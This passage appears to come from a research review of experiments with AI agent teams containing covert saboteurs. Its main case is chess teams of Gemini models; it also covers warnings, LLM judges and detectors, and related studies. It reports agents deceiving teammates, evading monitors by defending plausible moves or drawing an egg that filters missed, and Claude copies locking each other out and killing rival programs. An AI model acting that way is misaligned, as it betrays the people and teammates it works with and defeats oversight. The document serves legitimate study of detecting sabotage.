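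The result depends on the assumed spread of the scores. If the spread were only 300 centipawns, the p-value for the gap would fall to 0.07. A spread of 300 may be more accurate for the plain team, which had few disastrous games. Only a tenth of its final scores were below about −77, while a tenth of Gemini's scores when playing alone were below −608. The scores of a team with a bad member probably vary more. The actual spreads are in the game logs.

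The means alone cannot establish that the gap of 177 centipawns was more than chance, or that warning team members of a possible saboteur closed it. The warned teams' mean final score was +145.2 with a weak player and +161.5 with the first saboteur, a gap of −16. The gap therefore changed by 193 centipawns, but the standard error of that change is about 224 because it combines the random variation in four sets of games.

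### An accidental repeat of the plain team

Some later games provide an unplanned check on the plain team's score. Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether an automated detector could protect the team from a saboteur. As a control, they also showed the detector's report to an otherwise plain team just before it voted. This team had a median final score of +93 and a mean of +3.5, compared with +198 and +270.7 for the plain team.

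The team did worse by a mean of 267 centipawns when it read the report, a larger drop than when it had a weak player. But a report could only affect the vote that followed it, and by then honest majorities had already backed nearly all the worst-grade moves, both in these games and in a second set with warned members.

So the team probably scored lower for some other reason, possibly chance. With a spread of 500 centipawns, two identical teams would differ by 267 centipawns or more in about one experiment in ten. The problem is common in tests of language models. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for computing error bars, when the same model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

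The difference may also come from a change in the model. The original games date from March and the games with the detector from September, and all of them used a preview version of Gemini that runs on Google's servers and could have changed in between. The worst moves are weak evidence of such a change. The plain team made 1 in 314 turns, and the later teams made 17 in 796. If those 18 moves had fallen on the 1,110 turns at random, the plain team would have had one or none only about 2% of the time. However, the teams differed in more than date, because half of the later games had warned members.

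The plain team's turn count is also odd. Twenty games of 20 turns would make 400 turns, and the logs contain 399 for the first saboteur and 398 for the later team without a bad member, but only 314 for the plain team. Only 14 of the plain team's games reached the twentieth turn, so the other six lasted 34 turns in total, an average of fewer than six each. Checkmate or a draw can end a game early, but seldom that early. Those six games make up 30% of the baseline, and the team had much less time to make mistakes in them than the other teams had in their games.

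The ratio between the saboteur's effect and the weak player's is very sensitive to the plain team's 20 games, which are a doubtful baseline. If the later team's mean of +3.5 replaced the plain team's, the first saboteur would lower the team's score by 93 centipawns and the weak player would raise it by 83. By the medians, the weak player would lower the score by 2 centipawns and the saboteur by 209, about a hundred times as much. The sabotage gap is the difference between the two effects, so the plain team's score cancels out. The gap is 177 centipawns by the mean and 207 by the median with either baseline.

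The evolved saboteur's games are in the later batch, so the later team is arguably a better baseline for them. They are 378 centipawns worse than that team's games by the median but only 62 worse by the mean. The weak player has no games in the later batch, so any gap between it and the evolved saboteur could partly reflect a change in Gemini.

### How many games it would take

With 20 games per team and a spread of 500 centipawns, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 440. The number of games needed to detect a smaller gap $\delta$, given a standard deviation $\sigma$, is approximately

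$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

for each team. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of reaching it if the gap is real. For a gap of 177 centipawns and a spread of 500, this gives 2 × 250,000 × 7.84 / 31,329 ≈ 125 games per team. At the Ghent study's average cost of about $2.27 per game, 250 games would cost a little under $600. A game with the weak player took about 35 minutes and one with the first saboteur 68, so playing them all one after another would take nine days, but games can run in parallel.

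Detecting a gap of 100 centipawns, the smallest that Le Mercier and colleagues consider meaningful, would require about 392 games per team and cost about $1,800. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games required, so that number depends heavily on whether the true gap is closer to 200 or 100 centipawns.

Shared openings can reduce these numbers at no cost. Every team plays the same openings, with the same color in each. If an opening is hard for one team, it is probably hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that common difficulty. Miller recommends this for tests of language models in general, where two models answer the same questions. If the two teams' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of games per team falls to

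$$n_{\text{paired}} = n\,(1-\rho)$$

The table shows roughly how many games each team would need to detect a gap of 177 centipawns.

| Spread per game | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45 | 32 | 23 |
| 500 | 125 | 88 | 63 |
| 600 | 180 | 126 | 90 |

With a spread of 500 and a correlation of 0.5, the cost for both teams falls below $300. The real correlation could be much lower, since two games from the same opening may have little in common after a few moves. The published joint test doesn't seem to use the pairing. Its p-value for the weak player fits the formula for unrelated sets of games (0.12) better than the formula for pairs (0.18).

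Turns from the same game are not independent, so the almost 400 turns in 20 games provide less evidence than 400 independent observations would. A team in a lost position faces one difficult choice after another, and a terrible move on turn 5 affects the candidates on turn 6. *Clustered* standard errors account for this by treating each game as one group of related observations. *evalci* cites cases from language model testing, with repeated answers to the same question, where clustering made the standard error more than three times larger. If the standard error tripled here, 400 turns would give only as much precision as about 44 independent ones. The significant result from the second round of tuning has this weakness if its p-value treats 1,966 turns as separate observations.

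New games should include a fresh plain team, and the teams should take turns so that any change in Gemini affects them all equally. The existing logs could already provide a first answer without new games. They contain 20 pairs of games in which the saboteur and the weak player started from the same opening, which is enough to compute the gap and its margin of error using measured spread and correlation instead of assumed values.

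## Can teammates tell sabotage from incompetence?

Members of the teams described so far had little reason to suspect one another. Le Mercier and colleagues also tested a *warned team*, whose members were told in all three phases that one of them may be a saboteur. If members can recognize sabotage, the warning should help them against a saboteur but make little difference when the bad member is merely weak. The table shows the final scores, in centipawns, over 20 games of each kind.

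| Bad member | Median, unwarned | Median, warned | Mean, unwarned | Mean, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | +46.5 | +270.7 | +159.2 |
| Weak player | +91 | +64 | +86.7 | +145.2 |
| First saboteur | −116 | +72 | −89.9 | +161.5 |
| Evolved saboteur | −284.5 | +145 | −58.9 | +246.3 |

The sabotage gap disappears in the warned teams. They finished slightly higher with the first saboteur than with the weak player, and higher still with the evolved saboteur, by 81 centipawns in the median and 101 in the mean. They also did better with the evolved saboteur than with no bad member. A member who argues for weak moves on most turns probably doesn't improve the team, and these differences are small enough to be luck, given the standard error of about 158 centipawns estimated earlier.

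The best evidence that the warning helped comes from the games with the evolved saboteur, where the warned team's mean was 305 centipawns higher than the unwarned team's. By the same rough calculation, chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

The moves themselves suggest a smaller benefit than the final scores do. The unwarned team played 19.7% of the bad moves that the evolved saboteur pushed for, and the warned team played 17.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the first saboteur, the rate fell from 15.2% to 10.4%. With the evolved saboteur, the average loss per turn fell from 39.9 to 31.5 centipawns. Over 20 turns, that reduction adds up to about 170 centipawns, a little over half of the difference in final scores. So the warned team seems to have played somewhat better without becoming much harder for the evolved saboteur to persuade.

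The warned and unwarned teams also faced different saboteurs. The first saboteur used prompts from the first round of tuning against unwarned teams and from the second round against warned teams. The evolved saboteur used the same 20 strategies against both, but the rule for which candidate move it analysed first differed. It always received the best or the decent candidate when playing with warned teams, but with unwarned teams it could receive any candidate and had to praise and push for the move if it was bad.

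This difference could favor either side. The saboteurs in the warned games wasted fewer turns praising bad candidates, which never worked. But they also pushed for the best move by mistake more often, on 23% of turns compared with 11% to 14% in the unwarned games.

### The price of suspicion

In teams with no saboteur, the warning seems to have done harm. The median fell by about 150 centipawns and the mean by about 110, while members used 57% more thinking tokens per turn (roughly 6,700 instead of 4,200). Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the loss to members spending that effort on deciding whom to trust instead of on the board.

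The size of the loss is uncertain because it depends on the plain team's 20 games, a doubtful baseline. The later games in which members read a detector's report provide a second comparison between warned and unwarned teams with no bad member. In those games, the warned team had a lower median (+33 against +93) but a higher mean (+60 against +3.5).

An experiment with a cooking game found a similar drawback. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) placed a misaligned agent in teams of four playing a version of Overcooked, a game in which players coordinate in real time to prepare meals. One kind of bad agent said one thing and did another, one took over its teammates' jobs, and one disrupted the team's overall progress. Over 720 episodes, the teams eventually named nearly all of the bad agents, but they recovered only when a single message both named the culprit and explained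 what was going wrong. Prompting agents to identify the source of a problem helped in the hardest case, but it made teams without a bad agent perform 37.5% worse.

The results from the warned chess teams don't settle the dispute between the deception view and the argument view. The deception view predicts a smaller gap, but a warning might also shrink the gap without teaching anyone to recognize deception, by making members check every claim more carefully. More careful checking would help most against plausible arguments for slightly inferior moves, whoever makes them, and least against the weak player's obvious errors, which the team already rejects.

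### Whom the warned members accused

The transcripts show members treating mistakes as proof of bad intent. In one game with a weak player and no saboteur, all three Gemini members called the weak player an imposter because it had put a bishop and a queen on the wrong squares. Such mistakes are expected from a model that can barely play chess.

Competent members also accused each other. In a game with four honest Geminis, Aria declared Dmitri the imposter because he had described an impossible pawn capture. On the same turn, Bastien accused Clara because she had missed that a queen defended a square.

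In another game without a saboteur, Clara accused herself. She noticed that her first analysis had made a false claim about a knight and suggested giving away the queen. She concluded that she "must have been the imposter in the first phase" or else, as was actually the case, had suffered a severe malfunction.

Some accusations were correct. In a game with a real saboteur, a member pointed out that Clara was exaggerating the danger of a pawn advance and had invented an easy reply to a queen move. Two members identified the saboteur in that game. Le Mercier and colleagues don't report how many accusations the warned members made or what share were right, so these examples show the kinds of mistakes members made but not how common they were.

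The researchers propose that suspicion does less damage when a team has a bad member. In their account, warned members suspect whoever performs worst, so the team ignores bad advice if that member is a saboteur or a weak player. If all four members are honest and competent, they waste effort suspecting one another. This would explain why the warned teams did no worse with a bad member than without one, although chance would explain it too.

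If the account is right, a false accusation against the weak player does the team little harm on that turn, because members only have to notice that the advice is bad to choose a good move. The reason for the bad advice matters when someone has to decide what to do about the member. A weak model needs replacing, but if the member is a saboteur, someone should investigate who changed its instructions and what else it has affected.

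Members also sometimes confused honesty with competence. The detector's report in the later games gave each teammate's estimated probability of being a saboteur. In 25% to 29% of the summaries of members' pre-vote reasoning that discussed the report, the member took a low probability to mean that the teammate's chess was accurate. Dmitri, for example, gave up his own choice and voted for a mediocre capture because its three supporters all had a probability of 0.00.

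The report left out the reader's own score, which led some warned members to suspect themselves. In games without a saboteur, about 60 of 1,525 summaries included this suspicion. In one, Clara reasoned that she was probably the imposter because her three teammates were innocent. She then abandoned her recommendation and voted for the worst candidate.

### A model as judge

A judge that isn't playing might do better, since it can give the transcript its full attention. Le Mercier and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to read transcripts and decide whether a given member was a saboteur. It caught 52 of 132 saboteurs (39%) and wrongly accused 22 honest members, so about 30% of its accusations were false.

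Most of the 80 saboteurs the judge missed had argued sensibly for a move that looked decent. The judge reasoned that a saboteur would push for a bad move, so a member who made a good case for a reasonable one must be honest. The Ghent saboteur exploits this assumption by pushing for moves it can defend.

Most of the 22 false accusations were against members who had changed their minds between their first analysis and their recommendation. The judge took this as a sign of manipulation, but the discussion is meant to change minds, and when the plain team changed its mind, it usually switched to a better move.

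When the judge was right, it relied on three kinds of clue: some saboteurs mentioned a teammate's candidate too early, some used stock phrases from their instructions, and some made factual errors, such as misplacing a piece or inventing a capture. Factual errors don't distinguish sabotage from incompetence well, because an honest weak player makes them too. The researchers don't report how the judge rated the weak player. Almost all the saboteurs in this test came from the first two rounds of tuning, before the researchers began to remove telltale phrases.

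Gemini did much better in a second test with 240 saboteur messages and 720 honest ones. It caught 87% of the saboteur messages without seeing any examples and over 99% after seeing ten labelled ones, so the first result isn't a fixed limit on what it can detect. But even with the examples, it flagged 6.4% of the honest messages as sabotage. At that rate, a 20-turn game with three honest members would have about four false accusations. The honest members in this test were all Geminis too.

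The detector used in the later games is a small language model that Le Mercier and colleagues trained to classify each member's messages. When it silently removed a flagged member for the rest of the game, the team again did about as well as one with no saboteur.

The detector's false alarms on the weak player are not reported. In games without a saboteur, it raised only one false alarm in 796 turns, but all four team members in those games were Geminis, and no live game paired the detector with the weak player. Its training data included nearly 800 of the weak player's messages, labelled as honest, so even if it never flagged the weak player, it might only have learned to treat text in Grok's style as innocent. A fairer test would use a weak model that wasn't in the training data, along with a saboteur built on Grok.

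### Finding the liar and choosing well

Human players have faced a related problem. Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reports on a game from the online forum LessWrong in which a weak player, advised by three better players, faced a stronger computer opponent. One adviser was honest and two secretly wanted the player to lose. The game was meant to imitate the situation of a person who needs advice from more knowledgeable AI systems but doesn't know which of them to trust.

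Alex, the player in the first game, won after about two and a half hours, but at the end he put a 70% probability on a lying adviser being honest. The liar had earned this trust with good advice. When Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move, the liar objected that it could get the queen trapped and was probably a plot to help the opponent. Zane's recommendation was an honest mistake that looked like sabotage, and engine analysis later showed that the liar's quieter alternative was the best move. Later in the game, Alex turned down a good suggestion from Zane because it involved a suspicious-looking sacrifice.

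In the second game, by contrast, the player, Max, lost but identified both liars afterwards. He was new to chess, and his advisers were much stronger, with online ratings of about 1900. After the game he was sure that one of them had lied, and once he learned that there had been two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. During the game, though, he was short of time and followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder.

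Alex won without identifying the liars, while Max lost despite identifying them. Two games are far too few to show how often either happens, and they differed in the players' strength, the opponent and the amount of confusion over chess notation. Neither game included an adviser designed to be incompetent. Still, the games suggest that a team's results are a poor measure of whether its members know whom to trust. The warned Ghent teams' good results with a saboteur likewise don't prove that they had recognized it.

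### Innocent agents that looked guilty

Mistaken suspicion also occurs in teams that do very different work. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a contest in the AI Village, a project in which language models from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer and a lasting memory. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and those that rolled a one became saboteurs for the day. They had to slip references to eggs into the game without getting caught. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect.

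Clumsy agents drew suspicion whether or not they were saboteurs. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems made it unusually quiet on the first day, and other agents began to distrust it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see the word "egg" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. The other agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which apologized. According to Tekofsky, the more competent agents could mistake their weaker teammates' blunders for sabotage.

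Some real saboteurs were clumsy too. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. The two agents that escaped detection, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each succeeded on a second attempt after learning from earlier failures. Opus 4.6 drew a shape that resembled an egg, which the other agents' text filters could not detect. In this contest, apparent incompetence therefore predicted accusations better than it predicted guilt.

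The contest was a single run with no controlled comparison. Two of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, never rolled a one and so never had a chance to be the saboteur, while others had more than one chance. All the agents also learned from the rules to expect saboteurs, as the chess teams did from the warning.

Agents can suspect sabotage without being warned about it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model worked on a shared machine, where each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. None knew that the others existed, so they kept overwriting one another's work. All the models tested quickly assumed that the interference was deliberate. They locked one another out of the machine, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code.

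Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model in which agents had received conflicting instructions. The agents were right that others were undoing their work but wrong about the reason, and their response turned an accidental conflict into real sabotage. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents realized that their instructions conflicted. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent forcing out the others or were never settled. Because no episode had a planned saboteur, the experiment can't show whether the models that made peace most readily would also have been easy to fool.

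### A saboteur that thought it was right

Teams can also make the opposite mistake and accept sabotage as good practice. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, six copies of a small OpenAI coding model studied random networks. One coordinated the work, one audited the others, three ran simulations and one wrote up the analysis. In six of the eleven runs, one agent received secret instructions to distort the results, for example by removing outliers on only one side and describing strong effects as modest.

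The traitor's role affected what the team noticed. As a simulation lead, it corrupted raw data, which teammates could compare with theoretical predictions. In one such run, the coordinator demanded a correction six times, the traitor refused, and the team submitted an incomplete study. As the analyst, the traitor rescaled all the results incorrectly. The auditor objected that the change was undocumented, so the traitor documented it, and the auditor approved. As the auditor, the traitor rewrote its teammates' code at least six times, and the final data were the version it had corrupted.

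These agents mostly checked whether a step followed the procedure, and much less often whether it made scientific sense. The author suspects the auditor's instructions partly explain this. Eleven runs with one model and one task can't show how common this is. The control runs also replaced the traitor with a competent agent, not an incompetent one.

The traitor was also sincerely misled, like the member proposed earlier for the chess team. The model refused direct requests to commit scientific fraud, so the experimenter presented the distortions as strict scientific standards and told it to distrust anyone who objected. An honest member usually accepts a correction, so the traitor's repeated refusals to correct the data might look like evidence of malice, but it was acting on false information about what good science requires.

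### What a longer record could show

A single bad recommendation says very little about intent, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a team has recorded a member's recommendations $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and wants to know whether the member is a saboteur or a weak player. If the turns are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur}\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(\text{weak}\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}=\frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{weak})}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_t\mid\text{saboteur})}{P(m_t\mid\text{weak})}$$

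By the earlier figures, the first saboteur recommended a move other than the best one on 89% of its turns, and a random player would do so on 75%. One such recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.89/0.75 ≈ 1.2, which would raise a team's estimate from 50% to 54%.

Counting bad recommendations over many turns distinguishes sabotage from incompetence only slowly. At these rates, it would take about 48 turns with a real saboteur on average, or more than two full Ghent games, before the odds of sabotage reached 20 to 1.

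The kind of mistake is more informative. A random player recommends the worst candidate a quarter of the time, while a saboteur mostly avoids it. Suppose the saboteur recommends the best candidate on 11% of its turns, the decent and mediocre ones on 42% each, and the worst on 5%. (The 11% is from the Ghent games and the other figures are invented.) Starting from even odds, the odds that the player is a saboteur would reach 20 to 1 after about 11 turns, well within one game. If there were only one saboteur for every 99 random players, it would take about 29 turns.

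The Ghent teams could not have used this kind of evidence because their members saw no earlier turns. Teammates would also need a way to grade old recommendations, such as looking at how the position developed or asking an engine afterwards. Le Mercier and colleagues note that their main dataset labels single turns, so it can't reveal patterns such as one member consistently favoring weaker moves.

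Some models can already use a record to spot an unreliable source. In another Anthropic experiment, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

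But a scout with bad eyesight could produce the same contradictions as a liar. To tell them apart, the listener would have to check which decisions the errors favor and when they occur. Honest errors should sometimes favor the right decision and sometimes the wrong one, and they should be just as common when nothing depends on them. A saboteur's errors should occur mostly where they do harm.

Even this pattern can mislead. A weak player that falls for tempting moves will look more like a saboteur than a random player does. A saboteur can also give good advice for a while, as the liars did in the first Deception Chess game. A competent member with false information could make exactly the same recommendations as a saboteur, and only its private reasoning would show that it believes what it tells the team.
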